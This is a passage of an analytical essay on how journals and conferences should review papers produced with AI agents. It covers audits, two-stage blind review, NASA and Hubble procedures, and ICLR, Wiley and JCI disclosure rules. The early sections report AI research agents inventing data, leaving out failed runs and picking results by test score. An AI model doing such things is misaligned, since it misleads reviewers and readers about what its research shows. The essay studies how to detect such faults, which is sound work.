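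Reviewers of such work need to know which model did the research so that they can have a different model, or a person, check it. Somebody who reviewed Chen and colleagues' paper with Claude's help, and did not know that Claude had run the experiments, could miss the same errors Claude missed.

### Who pays

Checking a paper can cost more than producing it. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers in their study $150 an hour. At that rate, two experts who each spent four hours checking the files of a FARS paper would cost $1,200, more than the $1,120 the paper cost to produce. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours, far faster than anybody could check them.

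A venue can shift much of the work of checking a paper to its authors. Mathematicians who submit a Lean proof have already done the most laborious part, and a referee can confirm the proof by computer. Experimental researchers can supply code that reproduces the main table with one command, and a list showing which log file each number came from. The venue can refuse to send out an agent-run paper that lacks these, so that no reviewer spends time on it. This would deter people who submit ten unchecked papers in the hope that three get through, because each paper would take them some work.

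Asking for logs puts a burden on authors who disclose their AI use, and they may reasonably feel penalized for their honesty. It is still fairer than lowering their scores, which hurts careful and careless authors alike, because providing logs is little extra work for an author who kept them and checked the results. Agents usually record what they do anyway. But some careful authors can't share everything. Logs may contain patients' records or a company's code, and a username in a file path can reveal an author's identity at a double-anonymous conference. Those authors need another option, such as letting a trusted checker inspect the files on the authors' computers.

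Careless authors gain the most from hiding their AI use, since an audit would expose their carelessness. Provenance-aware verification therefore has the same weakness as any other policy that relies on authors to disclose AI use honestly.

### Should every paper face the same checks?

The simplest alternative to hiding a paper's provenance is to check every paper the same way. Most of the failures reported in the FARS audit can also occur in human work. People invent data, leave out failed runs and train on test data by mistake. Luo and colleagues compare the agents' selection of results by test score to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that works. If failing a check is enough to reject an AI-generated paper, it should be enough to reject a human paper too.

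Unequal checks can also make equally reliable papers appear to differ in quality. Suppose 20% of agent-run papers and 20% of human-run papers have a serious fault in their code. A journal audits every agent-run paper and finds three-quarters of the faults. It gives human-run papers an ordinary review, which finds only a quarter. The journal will report faults in 15% of agent-run papers and 5% of human-run papers, and its editors will conclude that agents are three times as unreliable. They may then audit agent-run papers even more closely. Readers could make the same mistake if they compared the 27.9% in the FARS audit with the rate at which journals catch misconduct in ordinary papers.

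The argument for targeting audits at agent-run papers is that journals can't audit every paper. Suppose a journal has 100 agent-run and 100 human-run papers and can audit only 40, and that an audit finds any fault there is. If 30% of the agent-run papers and 10% of the human-run ones have faults, auditing only agent-run papers will find about 12 faulty papers, while dividing the audits equally between the two groups will find about 8. This advantage depends on agent-run papers having more faults and on their authors disclosing that they used agents.

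The same requirement can also be harder for some to meet than for others. A chemist who runs reactions by hand has a notebook, not a complete log of every action, so a rule requiring such a log would exclude her, while an AI agent could comply automatically. A journal can ask both the same question, such as how many attempts failed before the published one, and accept different evidence from each.

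The most sensible policy depends on how much work each check takes. Software can confirm for every paper that the references exist, that the code runs and that the training and test sets don't overlap, so authors gain nothing by hiding AI use from those checks. The journal can save the slower checks, such as going through an agent's failed runs or searching the literature for an uncredited idea, for papers whose AI-use statements give a reason to do them. It should also run every check on a few papers chosen at random from all submissions, including those that report no AI use. These audits would sometimes catch authors who had hidden an agent's work. If the auditors didn't know which papers had reported AI use, the audits would also show whether human-run papers have as many faults as agent-run ones, which nobody can learn from FARS.

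## Does it help to score a paper first and reveal its provenance afterwards?

In two-stage review, reviewers score a paper blind before they see the AI-use statement or an agent's logs, and the venue limits how they may change their scores afterwards. A workable version has five steps.

1. The authors file their AI-use statement separately from the manuscript. Any AI use that is part of the method stays in the paper.
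2. Each reviewer submits a score, a written report and a note of how confident they are. The venue locks all three.
3. The reviewers discuss the paper without the statement. The editor then releases it to them.
4. A reviewer who wants to change a score has to name a concern that somebody can check, such as "the agent chose the test data and may have reused training examples". "I trust this paper less now" doesn't qualify.
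5. Somebody carries out the check. The editor receives a log of the old score, the new score, the concern and the result.

### One paper from start to finish

Suppose a paper describes a program that spots diseased wheat fields in satellite images. The paper reports 91% accuracy, against 82% for an older method. Three reviewers, Ade, Bruno and Clara, score it 7, 6 and 6 for a journal that requires an average of at least 6. They then read in the AI-use statement that an agent divided the fields into training and test sets and ran every experiment.

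Ade sees no reason to change his score. Bruno wants to lower his from 6 to 4 because AI agents make things up. The editor asks which result he suspects, but he has none in mind, so he keeps the 6. Clara asks whether the agent put neighbouring fields in both the training and test data. Neighbouring fields share weather and often disease, so the program could do well just by recognising the area.

A checker compares the coordinates and finds that 30% of the test fields border a training field. Without those fields, accuracy falls to 83%. Clara lowers her score to 3, Bruno to 4 and Ade to 5, and the average drops from 6.3 to 4. Bruno's score is now the one he first wanted to give, but he has a reason the authors can read and answer. If the checker had found nothing, the journal would have accepted the paper.

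If the same concern keeps appearing in a journal's logs, the journal should ask about it on the review form for every paper, since people can split data as badly as AI can.

The rule bars reviewers from lowering a score for something that nobody can look up, which excludes some reasonable doubts. For example, an agent may have discarded runs without logging them, and no check will find those runs. Only the editor can allow for that risk.

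### How NASA reveals the team after rating the proposal

NASA uses a similar sequence to choose which research to fund. Under its *Standards for Dual-Anonymous Peer Review* (2023), applicants submit an anonymous proposal and a separate document that names the team and describes its expertise and equipment. A panel rates all the proposals and finishes its written evaluations. It then receives the second document only for proposals with a realistic chance of funding. If the panel saw the other teams' documents, its members might recognise those teams when they applied again.

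The panel grades each team as uniquely qualified, qualified or not qualified, and must justify the highest and lowest grades in writing. It cannot then change the proposal's rating. The NASA official in charge, who has known the names throughout, can recommend against funding an unqualified team.

NASA allows a stricter assessment when a project depends heavily on special facilities, for example those needed to build hardware for suborbital flights. NASA must announce this assessment in the call for proposals, and officials must decide beforehand how much it will count. Applicants therefore know more about how NASA will use the second document than authors usually know about how a journal will use their AI-use statement.

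The Hubble Space Telescope's proposal review had adopted this order earlier, in 2018. Astronomers worried about giving telescope time to teams that couldn't do the work, so the organisers let panels see the team once the ranking was final (Reid, *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*). Under the rules in *HST Cycle 34*, a briefing for reviewers (Jones, 2026), panels get about 20 minutes to read the expertise statements. They can recommend disqualifying a team only by consensus, and its telescope time can't go to another proposal, so reviewers can't use disqualification to make room for a favourite. In eight years, no panel has removed a proposal at this stage.

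The second stage may be unnecessary, or allowing only 20 minutes and requiring consensus may make disqualification almost impossible. NASA reasons that a team that can write an excellent anonymous proposal can almost certainly carry it out, which supports the first explanation. But AI weakens this inference, because a polished paper no longer shows that its authors understood or checked the work. A second stage for AI provenance should therefore find problems more often than Hubble's has, and it would need more than 20 minutes.

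### What happened when the names disappeared

Hiding applicants' identities seems to have changed who got time on the Hubble telescope. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 applications over 16 rounds. The organisers began making the lead scientist's name less prominent in round 22 and removed all names in round 26. Men's success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than women's before round 22 and a little over 2 points higher afterwards. Male reviewers rated proposals led by women lower in round 21, but not in rounds 24 to 26.

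In round 26, panels selected 8.7% of the proposals led by women and 8.0% of those led by men. Reid calls this encouraging but warns against broad conclusions. If one place had gone to a man instead of a woman, men would have had the higher success rate, 8.3% to 8.0%.

NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* compares about 4,500 proposals from before the procedure was adopted with about 1,000 from afterwards, in three astrophysics and exoplanet programmes. Success rates barely changed for major research universities and non-academic institutions, but more than doubled for smaller universities and colleges. Of more than 800 reviewers who answered a questionnaire, 80% agreed that the procedure had improved the quality of review.

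These comparisons have no control group and don't show whether the selected projects produced better science. They also can't isolate the effect of revealing the team later. Of the five Hubble rounds that Johnson and Kirk counted as anonymised, only the last was fully anonymous and followed by a look at the team. So the figures support hiding names, but provide little evidence about whether a second stage helps.

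If a journal locks the individual scores but releases the AI-use statement before reviewers discuss the paper, the statement could still bias the final decision. Johnson and Kirk sat in on the panels of round 25, and Reid reports that they found no clear gender gap in the grades reviewers gave before meeting. A gap appeared in the final results, and almost half of the panel discussions had dwelt on the people behind a proposal. NASA puts an official called a leveler in the room, who can stop a discussion that strays from the science to the team.

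### Does the reviewer need to know?

Forensic scientists have a stricter version of this procedure. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one may start to see the suspect's ridges in the smudge. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records the result before seeing the suspect's.

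An earlier version let examiners revise their analysis freely afterwards if they documented each change. Dror and colleagues object that documenting a change makes bias visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest that laboratories cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but delete nothing from it. Laboratories could also record how confident the examiner was at the start. If the examiner later wants to reverse a judgement that had seemed certain, the laboratory could forbid the change or have a second examiner examine the evidence blind. Similarly, if a reviewer was sure of a proof but begins to doubt one of its steps after learning that AI wrote it, the journal could have another mathematician check that step without being told why.

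Dror and colleagues also distinguish information that an examiner needs for the task from information that the examiner doesn't need. A suspect's confession may matter a great deal to a court, but it doesn't help a fingerprint examiner compare prints, so a case manager can withhold it. The examiner does need the suspect's fingerprint, but seeing it may cause bias, so the examiner should see it as late as possible. The contents of an AI-use statement can be divided the same way.

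| What the statement reports | Does the reviewer need it? | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI translated or polished the text | No | After the decision |
| A language model labelled the data | Yes, to judge the method | From the start |
| An agent chose the test data | Yes, to decide what to check | After the blind score |
| A language model supplied the main idea | Yes, to search for earlier work | After the blind score |
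| Which company's model the authors used | Rarely | When a check depends on it |

Dror and colleagues also list the examiner's expectations from past cases as a source of bias, even though a base rate is real evidence. The examiner's job is to report what this fingerprint shows, and others will combine that report with everything else they know. If both the examiner and the court allow for the base rate, they count it twice, as reviewers and an editor do when each marks a paper down for AI use. The share of agent-run papers that turned out to be faulty last year is therefore relevant to the editor, but not to a reviewer who only has to report on this paper.

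People may disagree about what a task requires. In *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (2019), Gardner, Kelley and colleagues found that analysts' views of what is relevant varied considerably within and between forensic disciplines, and concluded that each discipline has to settle what is relevant before such procedures can work properly. A venue should likewise publish its own version of the table instead of letting each reviewer decide.

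The first row could hurt the chemist who had AI translate her paper if a reviewer wrongly guesses that AI did her research. The editor should be able to tell the reviewer that AI only translated the text, and the rules should let reviewers raise a score as well as lower it.

### Half of the procedure at a workshop

The AI Scientist's developers tried part of this procedure at the 2025 ICLR workshop, where reviewers scored the system's three papers without knowing which submissions were AI-generated. Reviewers could opt out of papers that might be AI-generated. The paper on generalisation in neural networks averaged 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions, and the developers then withdrew it as planned. The other two, on mislabelled training data and on pest detection, scored lower.

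The reviewers learned about the experiment afterwards, but nobody asked them to reread the paper or reconsider their scores. The developers still rated the paper a borderline accept after finding the overlapping data, but the reviewers might have judged it more harshly. One of the two reviews the developers published gave the paper a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on that form meant the reviewer had quite likely missed central parts of it. Under a confidence rule like the one Dror and colleagues suggest, that reviewer could have revised the score easily.

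*The AI Scientist-v2* argues that AI-generated papers should carry a clear public label. But it leaves open whether reviewers should judge the work on its merits before learning its origin, and calls on researchers to agree on what authors should disclose and when.

### Will reviewers change their minds?

People who revise an estimate often stay too close to their starting point, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has scored a paper 6 might keep that score even after a check reveals a serious fault.

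In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers anchor on their first scores when they revise them. They had 108 researchers review a fake paper whose main result was an animated graph, in which a new method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. Some reviewers saw the whole animation. Others saw one frozen frame, in which the rating reached only 2.23, and they scored the paper's evaluation lower. The experimenters then blamed a technical error, showed this second group the full animation and let them revise their scores. The revised scores showed no sign of anchoring, since a score from the first group was no more likely to be above a revised score than below it.

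This is reassuring, but a repaired graph is an unusually easy correction to accept, because it showed a clear improvement and the authors had done nothing wrong. An AI-use statement gives reviewers a reason to look for a new result but doesn't contain one. The two groups' overall scores also differed only slightly at the start, so anchoring would have been hard to detect in those scores.

Reviewers at real conferences seldom change their scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues cite figures showing that reviewers changed 9.8% of scores after reading authors' replies at NeurIPS 2016, and 13% at ACL 2018. Many of those replies may not have warranted a change. In another experiment they cite, 47% of reviewers changed a score after seeing scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. A journal should collect each reviewer's concerns about the AI-use statement before showing them anyone else's,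 so that one reviewer's alarm doesn't influence the others.

Some resistance to change is useful, since locking the blind score is meant to protect it from the label. If a reviewer ignores a serious finding, the editor can still read it in the log and overrule the score. NASA avoids the problem because its panels never revise a rating. A journal could do the same by leaving the score alone and asking reviewers separately whether the evidence in the paper is sufficient, given what the AI did.

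### Checks that come too late, and guesses that come too early

Blind reviewers may spend their time on the wrong parts of a paper. A reviewer with six hours might have spent two of them on the code if the provenance statement had come first. By the time it arrives, the reviewer has used all six and moved on to other work. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers joined the discussion after the authors' reply for only 34% of reviews. If reviewers returned independently at that rate, 28% of papers with three reviewers would have nobody to read the statement. A venue can reserve time for the second stage when it invites reviewers, or pay someone to do the integrity audit and send the reviewers the findings.

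Reviewers may also guess how a paper was produced before the reveal. Scientists correctly guessed the origin of about three-quarters of the physics proposals described earlier. A reviewer who guesses that AI was involved may mark the paper down in the blind score, then mark it down again after reading the statement. The editor can spot this if reviewers tell the editor their suspicions before the reveal and say whether these affected the score.

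NASA doesn't expect perfect secrecy either. It tells reviewers not to try to identify the team and to report any suspicion privately to the official in charge, who never confirms a guess. NASA attributes most of the benefit to making applicants describe their project without mentioning themselves, which keeps discussion on the project even when somebody recognises the team. This rule would work badly for AI, because authors can't explain how an agent selected its results without mentioning the agent.

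A reviewer who dislikes AI can also present prejudice as a checkable concern, and could ask for ten checks on every agent-run paper until one turns up a trivial error. Requiring a result before any change in score helps. The log helps too, because the editor can use it to see whether a reviewer's requests hardly ever uncover a fault that matters, and if so, stop acting on them.

### What the second stage costs

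A second stage needn't cover every submission. Review panels at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs Hubble's reviews, read expertise statements only for the proposals they recommend (STScI, 2026). The institute's latest round had over 200 reviewers for about 880 proposals.

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, and three reviewers spend four hours each on every paper, for a total of 12,000 hours. Only the 400 papers with the best blind scores go on to the second stage. If an agent did much of the research in 15% of these, as in the ICLR sample, reviewers have 60 statements to consider. If three reviewers spend half an hour each on every statement, that takes 90 hours. A four-hour check of each of the 60 papers adds 240 hours, so the second stage increases the total work by less than 3%.

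Delay may be a bigger problem than the hours of work. A journal that has waited three months for its reviews may have to wait several more weeks for the same people to answer a second message. And if only promising papers reach the second stage, it can't correct the score of a paper that reviewers marked down because they guessed wrongly how it was produced, unless the editor also includes papers where a reviewer reported a suspicion.

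### Two-stage review or editor-only disclosure?

Disclosing AI use only to the editor, as at Wiley, keeps the label from influencing reviewers' scores without a second round of review. It also makes one person responsible for allowing for the base rate. But an editor who handles papers from a whole discipline may not know what to ask. In the wheat example, an editor could easily have read that an agent split the data and not thought of neighbouring fields. Clara thought of them because she knew how crop disease spreads.

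Two-stage review uses that expertise and records how much the statement changed each score and why. By contrast, an editor who privately distrusts AI can reject a paper without anyone knowing that the statement mattered. But two-stage review takes the venue more time, and reviewers' prejudices can still affect the result when they revise their scores.

The two arrangements work well together. The editor can read every statement and start the second stage only when one raises a question a specialist could answer. The chemist's translated paper would go straight to a decision, while the wheat paper would go back to its reviewers. NASA already divides the work this way, since the official in charge knows the names throughout and the panel learns them late.

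It isn't clear whether any venue has tried the full two-stage procedure for AI provenance. Reviewers at the ICLR workshop scored papers blind and provenance was disclosed later, but the reviewers did not then judge the papers again. A conference that wanted to test the procedure would need a comparison group, because some reviewers change a score just because they are asked to reconsider. It could ask all reviewers of agent-run papers to look again, show the AI-use statement to a random half, and compare how many real faults each half found.

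## What rules have journals and conferences adopted?

Full labelling is the usual arrangement, apparently by default, because most venues that require an AI-use statement have authors put it in the paper.

Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 65 leading computer-science conferences in the first half of 2026 and found that 35 had rules on disclosing AI use. Twenty-nine of these borrowed closely from the policies of four professional societies, and 21 relied on the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM lets authors generate text, figures, data and code with AI if they disclose it in the paper, for example in the acknowledgements. Since early 2023, each society had made between one and four changes to its policy, all minor, while AI went from drafting paragraphs to running experiments. None of the four told authors what details to include in a disclosure. The International Science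 Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025) began a consultation on a common format that would cover each stage of research and writing.

Of the ten organisations that Li studied, nine require authors to disclose AI use. Seven of them require authors to report any use, however small its role, and two require only significant uses to be reported. None of the ten has a complaints procedure for authors who think a reviewer held their disclosed AI use against them.

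| Venue | What authors must report | Who sees it during review | What reviewers may do with it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Any use of an LLM, or only significant use (its documents differ) | Reviewers and chairs | No rule for disclosed use | Full labelling |
| ICLR 2027 | Twelve kinds of task | Reviewers and chairs | No rule in either AI policy | Full labelling |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Use that is non-standard or significant for the method | Reviewers and chairs | Reviewers learn that authors may use AI | Full labelling |
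| ACM | All AI-generated content | Reviewers, unless the venue removes acknowledgements | No rule | Full labelling |
| Wiley | More than basic language editing | Accounts differ | Authors learn that AI use is not grounds for rejection | Full labelling or editor-only |
| *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, November 2026 | Tasks and tools | Not specified | No "penalty" | Open; readers see the statement |
| JMIR Publications, September 2026 | What each tool did, in the methods section if it was part of the method | Reviewers and editors | Use it to decide where to look | Full labelling, with AI use guiding the checks |
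| AIES 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Ban on generated text |
| Agents4Science 2025 | How much AI did at each stage | Everyone | Assume that AI led the work | Separate venue |

### How ICLR enforced its 2026 rule

In August 2025 the program chairs of ICLR announced that authors had to disclose any use of an LLM, both in the paper and on the submission form. An LLM could even produce all of the research, provided that a human author took responsibility for it. But the ICLR reviewer guide mentioned only "significant" use, and Li found a similar condition in the rules for authors. An author who had ChatGPT fix three sentences and didn't disclose it would have broken the rule the chairs announced, but not the version limited to significant use.

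The guide told reviewers to notify the area chair if they uncovered significant AI use that the authors had not disclosed. It also asked them, in general terms, to be mindful of their biases. It gave no advice on how to handle AI use that the authors had disclosed.

On 19 November 2025, after public complaints, ICLR said it would desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. The chairs would act only on concrete evidence, so they could punish undisclosed AI use only if it left a visible fault, such as an invented reference. ICLR (2026) later said that enforcement for papers had mostly meant looking for references to publications that don't exist. Software extracted the references from every submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many references, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper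 into English. Area chairs and then program chairs checked the flagged references, and at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference and allowed appeals.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions (4%) for violations of all kinds. It did not report how many of these rejections were for invented references or how many were for undisclosed AI use.

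A venue can check the references in every paper, whatever its authors disclose about AI use, but this doesn't catch other kinds of errors. The AI Scientist's workshop paper could have had perfect references and still tested its model on training data. The check will also probably catch fewer careless authors as AI tools get better at looking up the papers they cite.

The chairs also ran AI-text detectors on all submissions and flagged those with a lot of AI text to area chairs, intending the flag to prompt a search for faults. But area chairs also had the authors' statement and scores from reviewers who had read it, so they could easily count the same AI use three times when recommending a decision.

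Midway through ICLR's discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's reviewing, and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. The chairs restored every score to what it had been before the authors' replies and gave the papers to new area chairs. If a venue withholds AI-use statements from reviewers, those statements could leak too. But the chairs' ability to recover earlier scores across the whole conference would help anyone who wanted to run two-stage review there.

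### What ICLR asks for in 2027

For the 2027 conference, whose deadline was 16 September 2026, ICLR made the AI-use section compulsory and listed the tasks it should cover.

| Part of the work | Authors must report | ICLR recommends reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Developing theories or frameworks; proposing or refining hypotheses | Finding topics or gaps; brainstorming |
| Mathematics | Formulating claims; supplying critical ingredients of proofs; helping to write proofs | None listed |
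| Experiments | Designing or commenting on methods and experiments; implementing methods | Suggesting parameters; creating or editing code; creating artefacts |
| Data | Generating synthetic data; cleaning data; thematic analysis; interpreting results | Writing survey questions; transcribing recordings |
| Literature | None listed | Finding and summarising papers; searching for information |
| Writing | Translation | Drafting; editing; figures; structure; titles; formatting references |

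The wording of ICLR's example section almost exactly matches the template that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed, including the sample checks. In both, two authors might have tested the generated code or searched the literature by hand to make sure an LLM's idea wasn't borrowed.

This is far more precise than the 2026 rule, but the list has odd results. The chemist who had AI translate her paper must report it, while an author who had a chatbot draft half the text need not. One reason to ask about translation is that it can introduce subtle errors, and the researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed rated the need to disclose it at 3.31 on a five-point scale, above code at 2.96. But Mohapatra and Pruthi would hide disclosures of language help from reviewers, while ICLR leaves them in the paper that reviewers read.

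Writing code could fall under either list. "Implement methods" is on the required list and "create or edit software code" is on the recommended one, but an agent implements a method by writing code. Neither list includes running experiments or choosing which results to report. If an agent ran forty versions of an experiment and its authors published the best, they could fill in every required item truthfully without mentioning the other thirty-nine, which a reviewer would most want to know about.

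The list also sorts AI use by task, although researchers care about how closely people supervised it. In the survey, respondents rated disclosure about half a point more necessary on average when told that the AI had done most of the work with loose supervision. Their ratings fell by almost as much when they were told that the author had led the work and verified the output. Authors can describe this supervision in ICLR's template when they explain how they checked the work, but only if they use that space well.

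Authors can still be vague about how much AI did. Leysen and colleagues found that most of the 2027 statements describe AI as helping, and some that mention experiments say only that it "helped" run them. They compare this to truthfully writing that a co-author "helped" when that person ran nearly all the experiments alone.

Authors seem to report more than they did a year earlier. Creating or editing code came up in 16.1% of the ICLR 2026 statements. In the 2027 sample, help with code was the most substantial use in 23% of statements, and many of the statements with a more substantial use probably involved code too. The new list may have prompted fuller answers, but coding agents also improved a great deal that year, so authors may have had more to report.

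### What ICLR tells reviewers to do with it

Neither of ICLR's two AI policies for 2027, one for authors and one for reviewers, explains how reviewers should weigh a paper's section on AI use. ICLR tells authors that their statements may help inform the community about how AI is changing research. The conference could inform the community just as well by publishing the statements after it decides which papers to accept.

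Hiding them until then would require removing the section from both the reviewer's copy and the public version, because ICLR posts its anonymous submissions on a public website while reviewers are still reading them.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* treats reviewers' own use of AI differently. Reviewers who let an LLM generate or edit any part of a review must also submit their original, self-written assessment. Authors never see this assessment, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the quality of the final review. ICLR could similarly withhold authors' AI-use statements from reviewers, whom they might prejudice, while letting chairs see them.

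### Names published after the decision

ICLR 2027 is double-anonymous only until the decisions. It planned to notify authors on 9 December 2026 and then reveal who wrote every submission, including the rejected ones. If a paper is withdrawn, ICLR names its authors immediately. The chairs point out that the conference has always done this, but they consider it especially valuable now. They argue that anyone who asks others to spend time on a paper should be willing to be publicly associated with it, whatever the outcome.

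This gives authors a reason not to submit work they haven't read, and it reveals nothing to reviewers. It also has a drawback for honest authors, because the AI-use section becomes public under their names. A doctoral student whose paper ICLR rejects may leave a permanent record that an agent ran her experiments, so she might write a vaguer statement even if she fully trusts her reviewers.

ICLR also limited submissions. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers. Each author may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review, usually meaning that none has published at a major conference in the field. The chairs say that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. A quarter of these were desk-rejected, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the committee. That quarter would be nearly 1,000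 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported in total, so the two counts must cover different sets of submissions.

The limits reduce the number of AI-generated papers without anyone having to identify them. They rely on authors' publication records, which are hard to falsify. But this also judges authors by a kind of group membership, and the chairs acknowledge that many papers with no committee member as an author were excellent. A careful newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back, while an established researcher can submit twenty careless ones. The chairs also worry that qualified reviewers will add their names to papers they didn't work on.

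### Promises not to penalise AI use

The two exceptions in Li's study both come from Wiley: the cover letter that only editors see, and the promise not to reject papers for AI use. The cover letter is doubtful, because Wiley asks authors in its *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) to describe AI use in the methods section, a disclosure or the acknowledgements. Enago, a company that sells editing services, lists the same places in its April summary, *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2026). Li rechecked his sources that same month, so the cover letter may come from a different Wiley document. But if authors follow the guidelines, reviewers will see many of their statements. Wiley would then be much closer to full labelling than to editor-only disclosure, and Li's sample would contain no clear case of editor-only disclosure.

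Wiley's promise about rejection stands, but its full wording lets editors consider disclosure. Wiley says evaluation should focus on the "quality, integrity, disclosure, and clarity of communication in the research", whatever technology the authors used. An editor could therefore fairly mark down a vague disclosure statement, and perhaps give some credit for a good one.

The medical journals *JCI* and *JCI Insight* make a similar promise. In their editorial of 16 November 2026, Jackson and colleagues say that every published paper must now state which AI tools the authors used and for which tasks. Because the rule covers published papers, the journals could collect the statement after acceptance, when reviewers could no longer penalise authors for what it discloses. Jackson and colleagues don't make clear whether the journals do this.

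The editorial's own AI disclosure reports that one author had used Google searches that return AI overviews. If that counts as AI use, almost every author has something to disclose, and only the details of a disclosure can inform readers.

Neither Wiley nor the *JCI* journals seem to have published evidence that their reviewers honour these promises. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since readers of creative writing kept penalising AI use despite several attempts by researchers to stop them. A journal could test this by removing the statement from a random half of its review copies and comparing the scores.

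### Should disclosure ever count as a sign of quality?

Li thinks venues should go further, and proposes four safeguards.

1. The guidelines for reviewers, and not only those for authors, should state that disclosed AI use is no reason to reject a paper or lower its score.
2. Reviewers should learn how to read a statement. They should take it as evidence of the authors' transparency and integrity, and never as a signal about the quality of the research.
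3. Venues should distinguish between kinds of AI use, from light editing to generating content. But at every level, a reviewer who marks a paper down should need a specific, named concern about the work itself.
4. Authors should be able to complain if they have reason to believe that disclosure affected the decision.

The second safeguard contradicts itself. If a disclosure statement is evidence of integrity, it is also evidence of quality, because honest authors are less likely to hide failed runs. A reviewer who followed the advice would think slightly better of authors who disclosed AI use than of authors who had none to disclose. Where disclosure is compulsory, filing a statement doesn't set authors apart. The 95 teams that submitted an identical paragraph to ICLR 2026 all complied with the rule.

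An AI-use statement can also help a reviewer judge a paper's quality. Suppose a paper describes a program trained on 8,000 hospital notes that a language model labelled as urgent or not urgent, and the statement discloses that nobody checked the labels. A reviewer should mark the paper down, but would have much less to object to if the authors had checked 500 notes and agreed with the model on 94% of them. The use of AI is the same in both cases. The difference is whether anyone checked the labels, which is a fact about the method that happens to appear in the statement. The reviewer would object just as much to 8,000 unchecked labels from a student.

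Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, takes nearly the opposite view from Li's. Writing for JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, she argues that editors and reviewers need the disclosure to evaluate a paper fairly and efficiently. She says that if AI generated, processed or analysed the data, authors should describe it in the methods section as they would any other instrument, rather than in a separate statement. In her view, reviewers can concentrate on what matters if they know what the AI did, where, and who verified it. Leung offers no data to show that disclosure saves reviewers time, but she distinguishes core methods from writing aids, and a provenance-blind venue would need a similar distinction.

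She helpfully compares disclosing AI use with declaring a conflict of interest. When reviewers learn that a drug's manufacturer paid for a trial, they check more carefully whether the authors switched the main outcome halfway through, but they don't usually mark the paper down. The funding is relevant to how far one should trust the trial, so if AI use is like a conflict of interest, it must sometimes bear on quality.

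Li's third safeguard fits this better than his second. It lets a reviewer who reads that an agent chose the test data inspect that data and lower the score for any problems found there. The safeguard would be stronger with the rule from two-stage review that somebody carries out the check before the score changes. Without that rule, a reviewer could lower the score just by writing "agents often choose bad test data", which is specific enough to pass as a named concern about the work.

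A venue can also apply the safeguard differently to each score. The ICLR chairs note that reviewers judge two separate things, whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. AI use may give a reviewer reason to check the proof, but it doesn't change how important the theorem is. Citing the AI-use statement to justify a low significance score would be a clear violation, and an area chair could spot it without being an expert.

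The complaints channel is the hardest of the four to make work. Reviewers who dislike AI rarely need to say so, because almost every paper has some weakness they can cite instead. An author who suspects bias would usually have only a low score as evidence. Complaints could also create a lot of work for the chairs. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers after review in 2026, so if one in twenty had led to a complaint, the chairs would have had about 420 cases to investigate. Complaints would be easier to settle at a venue with two-stage review, which records each reviewer's score before and after they read the statement.

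### A ban, a separate venue and a forum

The ban on LLM-generated text at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is narrower than Li's account suggests. AIES's *Call for Papers* expressly allowed authors to use LLMs to edit or polish text they had written themselves. The ban applied only to the paper's text, so an author could have had an agent run every experiment, written up the results by hand and still complied. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track later took a similar approach and enforced it with a detector.

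Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required every paper to list an AI system as first author. The human co-authors filled in a checklist of how much AI had done at each stage. AI systems wrote the first reviews, and human experts then judged the leading papers. Authors had no reason to hide AI use, since it was required for entry. But every paper carried the same label, so no one can tell from the results whether the label affects scores, or how the papers would have done alongside papers by humans.

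Separate venues also do little for results that matter to an existing field. If an agent finds an error in a widely used medical statistic, the people who need to know read the medical journals. Sending the paper to a venue for AI-generated work would save reviewers' time for human authors, but those readers might see the correction late or not at all.

Much AI safety research appears first on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Neither sends posts to reviewers before publication, so readers do the reviewing, and they see the author's name and any mention of AI from the start. In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators told authors they could write with AI's help if they added substantial value of their own and left out anything they had not verified or did not understand. As a rough guide, the moderators asked authors to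 spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

That rule concerns how carefully the author worked, which a label such as "AI-assisted" doesn't show. It is also hard to enforce because nobody can see how long an author spent. Forty minutes is enough to reread a post several times but hardly enough to rerun an experiment or go through an agent's logs. To check safety research that an agent carried out, a reader would still need the code and the records.
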